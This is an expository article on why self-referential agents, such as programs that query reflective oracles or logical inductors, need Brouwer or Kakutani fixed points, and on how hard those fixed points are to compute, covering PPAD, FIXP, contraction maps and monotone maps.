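# The computational cost of the fixed points that idealized reflective agents require

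## Why do agents that reason about themselves need fixed points?

Decision theory and game theory usually describe an ideal agent as assigning probabilities to what might happen in the world and picking the action with the best expected result. Most of these descriptions leave the agent outside the world it reasons about. Several theories put it inside, so that the world may contain the agent itself, copies of it, or equally powerful agents who act on their expectations of it. The agent's beliefs then help to determine the facts they are about. This influence can be described by a function that takes a set of beliefs and returns the probabilities that would hold if the agents had those beliefs. A set of beliefs that stays accurate when the agents hold it is a fixed point of this function, meaning that the function returns it unchanged. Theorems by L. E. J. Brouwer and Shizuo Kakutani guarantee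 that such points exist, but neither provides a quick way to find one. Theoretical computer scientists have long studied how much computation is needed to do so.

### Matching pennies between two programs

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins a dollar if the choices agree, and otherwise the mismatcher wins it. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) suppose that both players are computer programs with unlimited computing power and each other's source code, and ask whether each can predict the other.

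The obvious way for the matcher to predict the mismatcher's choice is to run the mismatcher's code. But that code runs the matcher's code in turn, so each simulation starts another and neither program ever reaches a choice. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this regress to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which cup Westley has poisoned by guessing what Westley expects Vizzini to think.

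Even if some cleverer method of prediction did finish, no definite prediction would remain correct once both players acted on it. Both programs are deterministic, so the game has four possible outcomes, and in each one the loser would have won by playing the other side of the coin. If both play heads, the mismatcher foresaw heads and should have played tails. If the mismatcher does play tails, the matcher foresaw that and should have played tails too.

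Extra computing power does not help. A halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether an ordinary program ever stops, would let a player predict ordinary programs, but in general not another program equipped with the same device. The economist Ken Binmore made the underlying point in 1987, in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote. A universal machine can work out what an opponent will do from the opponent's code, but it cannot do this perfectly "and simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

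The difficulty also arises outside games. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity, is itself uncomputable. A world that contains a Solomonoff predictor is therefore uncomputable too, and in such a world the method loses its guarantee of accuracy (jessicata 2015, *Forum Digest*). AIXI, an ideal agent built on Solomonoff induction, has the same problem. It cannot accurately model a game against another AIXI, according to *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley.

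Classical game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomize. Let *x* be the probability that the matcher plays heads and *y* the probability that the mismatcher does. The matcher prefers heads if *y* is above 1/2 and tails if *y* is below it; the mismatcher prefers tails if *x* is above 1/2 and heads if *x* is below it. Neither player wants to switch only when *x* and *y* are both 1/2. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of independent, possibly random strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Fallenstein and colleagues accept this answer but object that game theory reaches it by listing the players in advance as special objects. A program that meets other programs as ordinary parts of its world has no such list, so it needs some other way to hold accurate probabilities about them while they do the same about it.

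### The liar and the truth-teller

They propose an oracle, a device that any program may query, for questions of the form "does program *M* return 1 with probability above *p*?" *M* may query the same oracle, even about *M* itself. If *M* always finishes with a 0 or a 1, the oracle must answer 1 (yes) when the true probability is above *p* and 0 (no) when it is below *p*. When the true probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

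A one-line program shows why the oracle must be allowed to randomize. The liar program queries the oracle about itself with *p* = 1/2 and returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *a*, the liar returns 1 with probability 1 − *a*. If 1 − *a* were above 1/2, the rule would require *a* = 1, so 1 − *a* would be 0, a contradiction. If 1 − *a* were below 1/2, the rule would require *a* = 0, so 1 − *a* would be 1, also a contradiction. Therefore *a* must be 1/2, where the liar returns 1 exactly half the time and the rule lets the oracle randomize. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) states that every oracle that obeys the rule answers 1 to the liar's query with probability 1/2.

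The truth-teller program makes the same query about itself and returns the answer unchanged, so it returns 1 with probability *a*. The following is a derivation from the rule, not a published theorem. If *a* is above 1/2, the rule requires *a* = 1. If *a* is below 1/2, it requires *a* = 0, and if *a* is exactly 1/2, it imposes no constraint. The only consistent values are therefore 0, 1/2 and 1, and the program's code does not determine which one holds. Whether the oracle answers 0 or 1, the truth-teller returns that answer, which makes the oracle correct.

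Requiring consistency can determine the probability of an answer or allow several different answers. For two programs this small, we can find every consistent answer with a few lines of algebra. When thousands of programs query the oracle about one another, each answer changes the true probabilities that the other answers describe, and it is no longer obvious that any consistent set of answers exists.

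### The theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani

Brouwer's theorem holds that every continuous function from a compact convex set in finite dimensions to itself has a fixed point. Compact means closed (the set includes its edges) and bounded (it does not extend to infinity). Convex means that the straight line between any two points of the set stays inside it. For example, if you crumple one of two identical sheets of paper without tearing it and drop it on the other so that no part hangs over the edge, some point of the crumpled sheet will lie directly above the matching point on the flat one. The theorem can fail if any of its conditions is dropped. A ring, for instance, is not convex because it has a hole, and a quarter turn moves every point of it.

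In one dimension the theorem is easy to see. The function's graph is an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge. The curve starts on or above the square's rising diagonal and ends on or below it, so it has to meet the diagonal somewhere, and there the function sends a number to itself.

The oracle's rule does not fit this picture, because the required answer jumps from 0 to 1 as the program's true probability of returning 1 passes *p*, and a graph with a jump can miss the diagonal. No tie-breaking rule chosen in advance can fix this for every program, because different programs need different odds at the threshold. If the oracle always answers 0 at exactly *p*, the liar has no consistent answer. If it always answers at 50-50 odds, the liar has a consistent answer, but a slight variant does not. The variant returns 1 whenever the oracle answers 0, and returns 1 a quarter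 of the time when the oracle answers 1. It therefore returns 1 with probability 1 − 3*a*/4, which equals 1/2 only when *a* = 2/3. By the same reasoning as for the liar, 2/3 is the only consistent value.

Kakutani's theorem, published in 1941, deals with this by letting the function return a set of permitted values instead of one value. Suppose that a map assigns to each point of a compact convex set a non-empty convex subset of that set. Suppose also that the map has a closed graph, meaning that if a sequence of inputs and permitted outputs converges, the limiting output is permitted at the limiting input. Then some point, also called a fixed point, lies in the set that the map assigns to it. In the picture, the jump at *p* becomes a solid vertical line from 0 to 1, which the diagonal must cross. The line is solid because the set of permitted values must be convex. If the oracle could answer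 only "surely yes" or "surely no" at the threshold, the set there would contain only the two endpoints, and the liar would again have no fixed point.

Fallenstein and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove that a consistent oracle exists. They combine the answer probability for every possible query and the return probability of every program into a single point with infinitely many coordinates, then apply an infinite-dimensional extension of Kakutani's theorem.

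### What it costs to find one

An exact fixed point of a function *f* satisfies *f*(*x*) = *x*. An approximate fixed point, or ε-fixed point, is a point that *f* moves by at most ε. An algorithm can often output only an approximate fixed point, because the exact one may have no finite decimal expansion. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability *x* that a certain program will return 1. The program reads the forecast, draws two independent random bits that each equal 1 with probability *x*, and returns 0 if both bits are 1 and 1 otherwise. It returns 1 with probability 1 − *x*². The accurate forecast solves *x* = 1 − *x*², so it is the irrational number (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618.

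Bisection finds it quickly. At *x* = 0.5 the program returns 1 with probability 0.75, so the forecast is too low and a fixed point lies to the right. At 0.75 the probability is 0.4375, so the forecast is too high. At 0.625 the probability is about 0.609, so the forecast is slightly too high, and the search has narrowed to the interval from 0.5 to 0.625. Each evaluation halves the interval, and the sign of *f*(*x*) − *x* shows which half to keep. Locating an exact fixed point to within ε takes about log₂(1/ε) steps, which is 20 for a precision of one millionth and ten more for each further factor of a thousand.

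No method can be much faster. For functions on the unit interval whose slope has a fixed bound above 1, *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds* (2021) gives the number of evaluations needed to find an ε-fixed point as log(1/ε), up to a constant factor, when each evaluation may depend on the results of earlier ones. A method that must choose its evaluations in *k* batches needs about (1/ε)^(1/*k*), or roughly a thousand for two batches and a precision of one millionth.

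Being an ε-fixed point is also a weaker condition than being near an exact fixed point. For example, the function *f*(*x*) = *x* + ε(1 − *x*) on the interval from 0 to 1 moves every point by at most ε, so every point is an ε-fixed point, but the only exact fixed point is 1. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) describes the same problem with Scarf's algorithm, a classic method that divides the space into small cells and finds one where every point is an ε-fixed point. That cell may be far from every exact fixed point.

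Bisection relies on there being only two directions, left and right. At the centre of a square, the displacement *f*(*x*) − *x* is an arrow. Even if it points up and to the right, there may be a fixed point below and to the left, because the arrows can change direction on the way there. A single evaluation therefore cannot rule out half of the square. Testing a grid of points is an alternative, but a grid with 100 points to a side has 10,000 points in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in ten. Smarter methods exist, but they do not remove this growth. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) builds on a 1989 proof by Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis that a deterministic method that learns about the function only by evaluating it needs a number of evaluations exponential in the dimension.

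For self-referential agents, the dimension is the number of probabilities that must be consistent with one another. It is one for the liar, two for matching pennies, and a thousand for a thousand programs that each make one query about the others.

Computer scientists draw the line between feasible and infeasible at polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. For an input of length 60, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 3,600, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10¹⁸. The input length includes the number of digits of precision requested, so bisection counts as fast, because its steps grow in proportion to the digits, and a grid search counts as slow even in one dimension. Finding a fixed point is a search problem, which asks for an object that meets a stated condition, whereas a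 decision problem asks only for a yes or a no. Deciding whether a fixed point exists is trivial because Brouwer's theorem guarantees that one does, so all the difficulty is in finding it. Complexity theorists call the class for searches of this type PPAD. A solution to these problems always exists, but the known general methods may take exponentially long to find it.

### Self-reference is cheap

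Kleene's recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, shows that any program can obtain its own source code through a mechanical construction. The heavy computation therefore does not come from a program having to contain a description of itself.

Let *Q* be any program that takes two inputs, a piece of code and some data. We want a program *P* that, on any data, does what *Q* does when given *P*'s own code and that data. Let *s* be the editing operation that turns the text *t* of a two-input program into the one-input program "run *t* with the text *t* as the first input". Let *N* be a program that takes a text *t* and some data, computes *s*(*t*), and runs *Q* on *s*(*t*) and the data. Let *P* be *s*(*N*). Running *P* on some data means running *N* on its own text and that data, which means running *Q* on *s*(*N*) and the data, and *s*(*N*) is *P*. The code of *P*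 is a kind of fixed point, and constructing it requires only copying and pasting text, with no search. The same technique gives two programs access to each other's code, and the players of matching pennies get access this way.

Kleene's theorem does not guarantee anything about what a program will do with its own code. Suppose *Q* simulates the code it receives and returns the opposite of the result. Kleene's construction then produces a program that simulates itself and returns the opposite. This program never halts, because any output would have to differ from itself. So a program can obtain its own code with very little computation, but an accurate belief about what that code will do can require a Brouwer or Kakutani fixed point.

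### Two theories that pay for consistent beliefs

A reflective oracle is a randomizing device that obeys the threshold rule for every program, including programs that query the device. Wyeth and colleagues describe it as selecting "a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about one another. Agents that choose their actions by querying it can treat other such agents as ordinary parts of the environment, and when they meet in a game they play a Nash equilibrium. The oracle also solves a problem in Solomonoff induction. An optimal Solomonoff predictor is never computable, so it falls outside the class of computable worlds it was meant to learn. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) works with the class of predictors that programs can compute with one fixed reflective oracle. One member of that class gives every possible sequence of observations at least a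 constant fraction of the probability that any other member gives it. A related construction for agents embedded in their world, in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), is circular in the same way, since its oracle has to answer queries about a mixture of machines that consult the oracle.

A logical inductor deals with a different kind of uncertainty, about mathematical statements that a reasoner has not yet had time to prove or refute. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. The reasoner must set prices each day so that no polynomial-time trader can make unbounded profit at bounded risk. Such a market can price sentences about its own prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price on day *n* is below 80 cents. Traders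 would buy if the price were clearly lower than that and sell if it were clearly higher. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that over a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, the price converges to 80 cents. It ends up so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

The threshold in that sentence is as sharp as the liar's, but Garrabrant and colleagues require the amount a trader buys or sells to vary continuously with the prices. A trader that moves from buying to selling must therefore pass through a price at which it does neither. With this restriction, Brouwer's theorem is enough to guarantee a fixed point. Each day the market maker, the part of the inductor that sets prices, searches for an approximate one. The search has one dimension for each sentence involved in that day's trades.

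## What makes a Brouwer or Kakutani fixed point hard to compute?

The prices that a logical inductor's market maker searches for are guaranteed to exist, and so are the consistent answers of a reflective oracle. This guarantee rules out NP-hardness, the usual evidence that a computation is slow, so complexity theorists had to find another kind of evidence for these searches.

### Why NP-hardness does not apply

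NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula that make the formula true, or reporting that there are none. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

Megiddo and Papadimitriou showed in 1991 that a search problem is very unlikely to be NP-hard if it always has a solution and solutions can be checked quickly. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, gives the argument for Nash equilibria of two-player games. If finding an equilibrium were NP-hard, there would be a fast procedure that turns any formula into a game, and another that turns any equilibrium of that game into either a satisfying assignment or the answer "no".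 When no assignment satisfies the formula, the game still has an equilibrium, because every finite game does, and the second procedure turns that equilibrium into a "no". Anyone given the equilibrium could repeat both procedures and quickly confirm the "no", so every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. That would mean NP = co-NP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

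The problem becomes NP-hard when the required solution may not exist. Finding the Nash equilibrium with the highest payoff for one player is NP-hard, as *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* notes, although finding an arbitrary equilibrium almost certainly is not.

Problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist and can be checked form a class called TFNP. TFNP seems to have no hardest problem, as satisfiability is for NP, because its problems have solutions for unrelated reasons. For example, the proof that every whole number has a prime factorisation uses number theory, while the proof that every game has an equilibrium uses topology. In the early 1990s Papadimitriou proposed grouping the problems by the type of proof that guarantees a solution, and looking for a hardest problem in each group.

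### The End-of-Line problem

The proof of Brouwer's theorem rests on a fact about networks of arrows. If every node has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, the network consists of separate paths, loops and isolated nodes. A finite path has two ends, so anyone who knows one end knows that another exists.

The End-of-Line problem is to find another end of a path in a network too large to write down. Each node has an *n*-bit name. The input consists of two Boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of AND, OR and NOT operations. One circuit computes a proposed successor for any node, and the other computes a proposed predecessor. An arrow runs from *u* to *v* if the first circuit gives *v* as the successor of *u* and the second gives *u* as the predecessor of *v*. The node whose name is all zeros has an arrow out and none in. A solution is any other node with exactly one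 arrow, in or out. It need not lie on the path that begins at the all-zeros node.

With *n* = 100, the two circuits might fit in a small file, but the network has about 10³⁰ nodes. Following the arrows from the known start always leads to a solution, but it may take nearly that many steps. PPAD is the class of problems that can be translated into End-of-Line in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-hard if End-of-Line can be translated into it in the same way, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD.

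The class does not depend much on the details of this definition. Hollender (2021), in *Structural Results for Total Search Complexity Classes*, proves that the problem with a list of known starting nodes is equivalent to the problem with one. Knowing more starts therefore does not make the search easier, even though each one guarantees a further end.

Nobody has proved that End-of-Line has no fast algorithm. Such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, because if P equaled NP, every problem in TFNP, including End-of-Line, would have a fast algorithm. PPAD-completeness is therefore evidence that a problem is hard only on the assumption that End-of-Line is hard, and the next section examines how strong that evidence is.

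### From a forecast to a coloured triangle

A search for an accurate forecast can be turned into a walk along a line. Suppose a program reads a public forecast (*a*, *b*, *c*) of its own output, which is one of the letters A, B and C. It draws a letter with those probabilities and returns the next letter in the cycle, with A following C. It therefore returns A with probability *c*, B with probability *a* and C with probability *b*. The only accurate forecast is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Algebra is enough to find it for this program, but the method below works for any program whose output probabilities depend continuously on the forecast.

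The possible forecasts form a triangle whose corners are the three certainties. Cut each side into four equal parts and draw the parallel lines, which gives 16 small triangles with 15 corner points. At each point, compare the forecast with the program's true probabilities and write down a letter that the forecast overestimates. Unless the forecast is exactly right there is always such a letter, because both lists of probabilities add up to 1. If two letters qualify, take the one that comes first in the alphabet. The forecast (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), for example, leads to true probabilities (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), so its label is A. With certainty of C at the top, of B at the lower left and of A at the lower right, the labels are:

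```
        C
       B C
      B C C
     B B A A
    B A A A A
```

A forecast on the bottom side gives C no probability, so it cannot overestimate C, and only A and B appear there. Each of the other two sides likewise lacks one letter, and each corner carries its own letter. By Sperner's lemma (1928), any labelling with such a border contains at least one small triangle with three different labels. Mathematicians usually speak of colours instead of letters and call such a triangle trichromatic.

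The proof of the lemma is also a search procedure. A short edge is called a door if one end is labeled A and the other B. A small triangle with all three labels has exactly one door, a triangle with only the labels A and B has two, and every other triangle has none.

In the example, the bottom side has a single door, between the B in the corner and the A beside it, and the walk enters through it. The first triangle has labels B, A and B, so it has a second door, which leads to the triangle on its right. That triangle and the next two in the bottom row also have two doors each. The door out of the fourth triangle leads up into the second row, to a triangle with labels B, A and C. It has no other door, so the walk ends there after visiting five of the 16 triangles. The corners of this last triangle are the forecasts (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), and its centre is the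 accurate forecast.

No walk of this kind can branch or return to a triangle it has already visited, because no triangle has more than two doors. A walk could leave the large triangle again if the bottom side had several doors. But the labels along that side begin with B and end with A, so they change an odd number of times, which means the side has an odd number of doors. Each walk that enters and leaves through the bottom uses two of them, so at least one walk must end inside.

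A triangle with three labels gives an approximate fixed point because its corners are close together. At one corner, the true probability of A is below the forecast. If the program reacts continuously and the triangle is small, the true probability of A can exceed the forecast only slightly anywhere else in the triangle. The same goes for B and C. Since the true probabilities and the forecasts each add up to 1, and no letter's true probability is much above its forecast, none can be much below it either. Roughgarden shows that if the map stretches distances by a factor of at most λ, triangles with sides of ε/λ give an error of the order of ε.

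This is an End-of-Line problem in which each small triangle is a node. Evaluating the map at a triangle's three corners shows which doors it has, and so which triangles come before and after it. The corners also determine the direction of travel, because the walk always passes through a door with B on its left and A on its right. Small circuits can compute all this however fine the grid is. If each side is divided into a million parts, there are a trillion triangles, but identifying one takes only about 40 bits. In *d* dimensions the triangles become simplices with *d* + 1 corners and *d* + 1 labels, and the argument extends by induction. Finding an approximate Brouwer fixed point is therefore in PPAD. Scarf's algorithm carries out the same walk.

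### Hiding a line inside a continuous map

Membership in PPAD only sets an upper limit on how hard it is to find a fixed point, since easy problems belong to PPAD too. To show that the search is as hard as any problem in PPAD, one has to turn an arbitrary End-of-Line network into a continuous map whose approximate fixed points reveal the ends of the network's paths. The idea goes back to the 1989 paper by Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis. Roughgarden sketches a recent version.

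Each node gets its own point in a cube, and each arrow gets a thin tube that joins the points of its two nodes. Tubes meet only at shared nodes. The map is *f*(*x*) = *x* + *g*(*x*), where *g*(*x*) is the displacement of *x*. Inside a tube, the displacement points along the arrow. At a node where one arrow arrives and another leaves, it turns gradually from the first direction to the second. Far from all tubes, it points in one default direction. In between, it is a weighted average of the nearby tube's displacement and the default, which keeps the map continuous.

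The displacement shrinks to zero only at the end of a path, because there it has no further direction to turn to. The known starting node is also an end, so the construction puts it in a corner of the cube and makes the displacement there point away from the corner. Any point that the map moves by less than ε then lies near an unknown end, and the point's position identifies the node.

If a tube ran exactly opposite to the default direction, averaging would make the two cancel somewhere between the tube and the open space, and the map would have a fixed point that corresponds to no end. Roughgarden's version avoids this by doubling the number of dimensions and pointing the default direction along the new ones, where no tube runs. The map must also be efficient to compute. Finding the displacement at a point requires the predecessors and successors of only a few nearby nodes, so small circuits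 for the network give a small circuit for the map.

Papadimitriou's original proof used three dimensions, where tubes can pass over and under each other. In two dimensions they have to cross. Reconnecting the four strands at a crossing removes it, so that each path turns away from the other and follows the other's continuation. This changes which start leads to which end and may split off a loop, but it creates no new end. Chen and Deng later proved that two dimensions are enough for PPAD-completeness.

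### How many dimensions, and how small an error

The difficulty depends on both the number of dimensions and the precision. If both are fixed and the map stretches distances by a bounded factor, checking a fixed number of evenly spaced points is enough. The search can be hard only if the number of dimensions or the precision grows with the input.

Papadimitriou's hardness result is for three dimensions, and Chen and Deng's is for two. Both require the error to be exponentially small in the length of the input, which amounts to asking for many correct digits. In one dimension, bisection finds those digits quickly, so the problem can be hard only in two or more dimensions.

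The grid can instead stay coarse while the dimension grows. Chen, Deng and Teng prove in *Computing Nash Equilibria* that finding a discrete version of a Brouwer fixed point is PPAD-complete on an *n*-dimensional grid with eight points to a side. In 60 dimensions, such a grid has more than 10⁵⁴ points, which leaves room to fold a very long path into it. Rubinstein later extended the hardness result to errors that do not shrink at all, discussed in the next section.

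The fixed-point problems in theories of self-referential agents are mostly high-dimensional, because they involve many unknown probabilities. Two decimal places of precision would often be enough for each probability, so hardness that appeared only at extreme precision would matter little here.

### Games between two players

Nash equilibria are a special case of Brouwer fixed points. Nash's proof that equilibria exist uses a map on the players' strategies. The map raises the probability of each move by the amount the player would gain by switching to it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It leaves the strategies unchanged exactly when no player would gain by switching moves. Finding an approximate equilibrium is therefore no harder than finding an approximate fixed point.

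A game that Roughgarden takes from McLennan and Tourky shows that finding an equilibrium can also yield a fixed point. Let *f* be any continuous map of a cube to itself. Alice picks a point *x* of the cube and Bob picks a point *z*. Alice loses the squared distance between *x* and *z*, and Bob loses the squared distance between *z* and *f*(*x*). Alice's unique best reply to any mixture of points Bob plays is the mixture's average, which is a single point. Bob's unique best reply to a single point *x* is *f*(*x*). In equilibrium *x* = *z* = *f*(*x*), so *x* is a fixed point of *f*.

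This game has infinitely many moves. To prove hardness for ordinary games, in which a finite table lists the payoffs, one has to compute *f* within the game. In the proofs, the probability of a move represents a number, and the payoffs are chosen so that in equilibrium one probability must equal, for example, the sum of two others. Combining enough of these constructions, called gadgets, simulates a whole circuit that computes *f*.

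Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed that finding an approximate equilibrium with exponentially small error is PPAD-complete for games with four players. Two independent proofs soon extended the result to three players. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, then proved that the two-player problem is PPAD-complete as well, though many researchers had hoped it would be easier. It is PPAD-complete even though a two-player game with whole-number payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities, and an algorithm by Lemke and Howson finds one exactly in finitely many steps.

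They also showed that it remains PPAD-complete when each player may forgo a gain of up to *n*⁻ᶜ, where *n* is the number of moves and *c* is any positive constant. For a game with a thousand moves and *c* = 1, that is a tolerance of one thousandth. So unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm can find approximate equilibria in time polynomial in both *n* and 1/ε, where ε is the tolerance. Agents that consult a reflective oracle play Nash equilibria against each other, so under the same assumption, the oracle's answers for such agents can't be computed quickly either.

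### Kakutani maps

A Kakutani map assigns a set to each point, and a computer needs a finite description of that set. Papadimitriou's early version of the problem described the set by listing its corners, which is often impractical. For example, when *d* queries to a reflective oracle are at their exact thresholds, the permitted answers form a cube with 2ᵈ corners, although one short sentence is enough to describe the cube.

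Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis (2022), in *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points*, instead describe the set by a separation oracle, which here is an ordinary circuit. Given a point, the circuit either confirms that the point lies in the set, up to a small error, or returns a flat boundary that separates the point from the set. They prove that finding an approximate Kakutani fixed point from such a description is PPAD-complete.

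Finding a Kakutani fixed point is at least as hard as finding a Brouwer fixed point, because a Brouwer map is a Kakutani map whose sets each contain one point. The proof of membership in the complexity class uses projection, which finds the point of a convex set nearest to a given point. Sending each *x* to the nearest point of its assigned set gives an ordinary map that leaves *x* in place exactly when *x* belongs to that set. A computer can approximate the projection using a separation oracle, and much of the paper is a proof that the errors stay under control.

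Their method requires the assigned set to change at a bounded rate as the point moves. A reflective oracle's rule violates this condition because it jumps at the threshold *p*. Replacing the jump with a steep ramp restores the condition and allows wrong answers only when the probability is close to *p*. The definition of an ε-reflective oracle permits these errors, since it requires correct answers only when the true probability differs from *p* by more than ε.

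### Exact fixed points

PPAD covers approximate fixed points. Exact ones may be irrational, and Etessami and Yannakakis introduced the class FIXP for them. To solve a problem in FIXP is to find a fixed point of a continuous function that an arithmetic circuit computes by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking maxima and minima. Finding the forecast that had to satisfy *x* = 1 − *x*² is an instance that needs only one multiplication and one subtraction in its circuit.

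Finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a three-player game is FIXP-complete. In a two-player game, each player's expected payoff from a move depends on only one opponent's probabilities, so once we know which moves the players use, we can find the probabilities by solving linear equations. With three players, the expected payoff involves products of two opponents' probabilities, and the solutions can be irrational. If a circuit can multiply only by constants and cannot divide, it has at least one rational fixed point, and *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* reports that this restricted version of FIXP equals PPAD.

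In practice, people ask for the first few digits of an exact solution, for a point close to it, or whether some coordinate is above a threshold. Computers can answer all these questions for problems in FIXP with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps in exponential time. Many of the questions are at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, which is to decide whether the sum of the square roots of some given whole numbers is at most *k*. Nobody knows how many decimal places a computer may need to settle a close case. It has been an open question since the 1970s whether the problem is in NP.

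Getting close to an exact fixed point can be far harder than finding a point that the function barely moves. According to *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, for every *n* there is a three-player game, with a description of length proportional to *n*, in which some set of strategies is almost as far as possible from every exact equilibrium. Yet no player can gain more than about 1/2^(2^(*cn*)) by deviating from those strategies, where *c* is a positive constant.

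Repeated squaring can produce such tiny numbers (this is a derivation, not a published theorem). Squaring 1/2 *n* times takes *n* multiplications and gives 1/2^(2ⁿ), which is already below 10⁻³⁰⁰ when *n* = 10. With this number as ε, the earlier function *x* + ε(1 − *x*) barely moves any point, although its only fixed point is 1. A small circuit can therefore require a precision that would take exponentially many digits to write down.

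This gap often doesn't matter to a forecaster. If *x* lists the announced probabilities and *f*(*x*) the probabilities that result from announcing them, then every forecast in an ε-fixed point is within ε of the true probability, which is enough for accuracy. Closeness to an exact fixed point matters to someone who wants to know what a perfectly consistent oracle would answer.

### Contractions

These hardness results all concern maps with no special structure. A contraction, by contrast, shrinks the distance between any two points to at most a fixed fraction, 1 − γ, of what it was. Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that applying the map repeatedly converges to it from any starting point.

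A group of programs gives a contraction if each reacts weakly enough to the forecasts. Suppose every program ignores the forecasts a tenth of the time, and otherwise its probability of returning 1 shifts by at most the largest change in any forecast. Then the largest difference between two lists of forecasts shrinks by at least a tenth at every step, so about 130 steps are enough to reduce it by a factor of a million.

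*A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026) notes that repeated application takes about (1/γ) log(1/ε) steps. This is quick when γ is one tenth, but when γ is one billionth, reducing the error by the same factor of a million takes about 14 billion steps, even though γ is only a few digits longer to write. The number of steps is therefore exponential in the length of the input, so researchers have looked for methods that do not slow down as γ shrinks.

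How hard it is to compute a contraction's fixed point depends on how distance is measured. For ordinary straight-line distance, a polynomial-time algorithm has existed since 1993. A contraction *f* shrinks distances and leaves its fixed point where it is, so the fixed point is nearer to *f*(*x*) than to *x*. It therefore lies on *f*(*x*)'s side of the flat boundary halfway between the two. One evaluation at the centre of the search region rules out about half of it, so something like bisection works in any number of dimensions. *Polynomial-time computation of ℓₚ-contraction fixed points for even p* (2026) extends the polynomial-time result to distances based on the sum of the *p*-th powers of the coordinate differences, where *p* is even.

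The natural distance between tables of probabilities is the max norm, the largest difference in any one entry. Under this distance, the points nearer to *f*(*x*) than to *x* need not lie on one side of a flat boundary, so the argument fails. *Computing a Fixed Point of Contraction Maps in Polynomial Queries* (2024) nevertheless gives a method that evaluates the map only polynomially many times. However, deciding where to evaluate next may require a brute-force search over about (1/ε)ᵏ points in *k* dimensions. Whether a polynomial-time method exists is an open question, and a positive answer would settle several long-standing problems about games that unfold over time.

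For a fixed number of dimensions *k*, *Quadratic Speedup for Computing Contraction Fixed Points* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, 2026) reduces the running time for computing a contraction's fixed point to precision ε from the order of (log(1/ε))^*k* to the order of (log(1/ε))^⌈*k*/2⌉. In ten dimensions and at a precision of one millionth, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the number of steps from about ten trillion to about three million.

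There is also reason to doubt that contractions are as hard as general Brouwer maps. Each application of a contraction shortens the distance between a point and its image, so a search can use that distance as a score to improve. This places contraction problems in PLS, the class of problems that can be solved by improving a score until no improvement remains, as well as in PPAD. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) shows that the problems in both classes are exactly those that gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill, can solve on a bounded region, though it may take very many steps. If a contraction problem were PPAD-complete, all of PPAD would lie inside PLS, which complexity theorists do not expect.

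### Monotone maps

A map is monotone if raising its inputs never lowers any of its outputs. Tarski proved in 1955 that every monotone map on a complete lattice, such as a finite grid, has a fixed point, even if the map is not continuous. The truth-teller program is monotone, unlike the liar program, because a higher forecast that it will return 1 makes it more likely to do so. Any group of programs that imitate one another is also monotone.

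The sharp jump in the oracle's rule is therefore no obstacle for imitators, as the following derivation shows. If the oracle always answers 0 at the exact threshold and we round every resulting probability down to a multiple of 1/*n*, the rounded map is still monotone, so Tarski's theorem gives it an exact fixed point on the grid. At that point the unrounded map raises each probability by less than 1/*n* and lowers none.

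A simple way to find such a point is to start with every probability at zero and apply the map repeatedly. The values can only rise, and they stop at the lowest fixed point. With *k* probabilities and *n* levels each, this may take nearly *kn* steps, which is exponential in the number of digits of precision. Better methods search the grid in slices. For a constant number of dimensions, the best bound cited in *The Quantum Query Complexity of Finding a Tarski Fixed Point* (Phillips, 2026) is log *n* raised to the power (*k* + 1)/2, with the exponent rounded up. In two and three dimensions this is about (log *n*)² evaluations, which *Tarski Lower Bounds from Multi-Dimensional Herringbones* (2025) notes matches the known lower bound.

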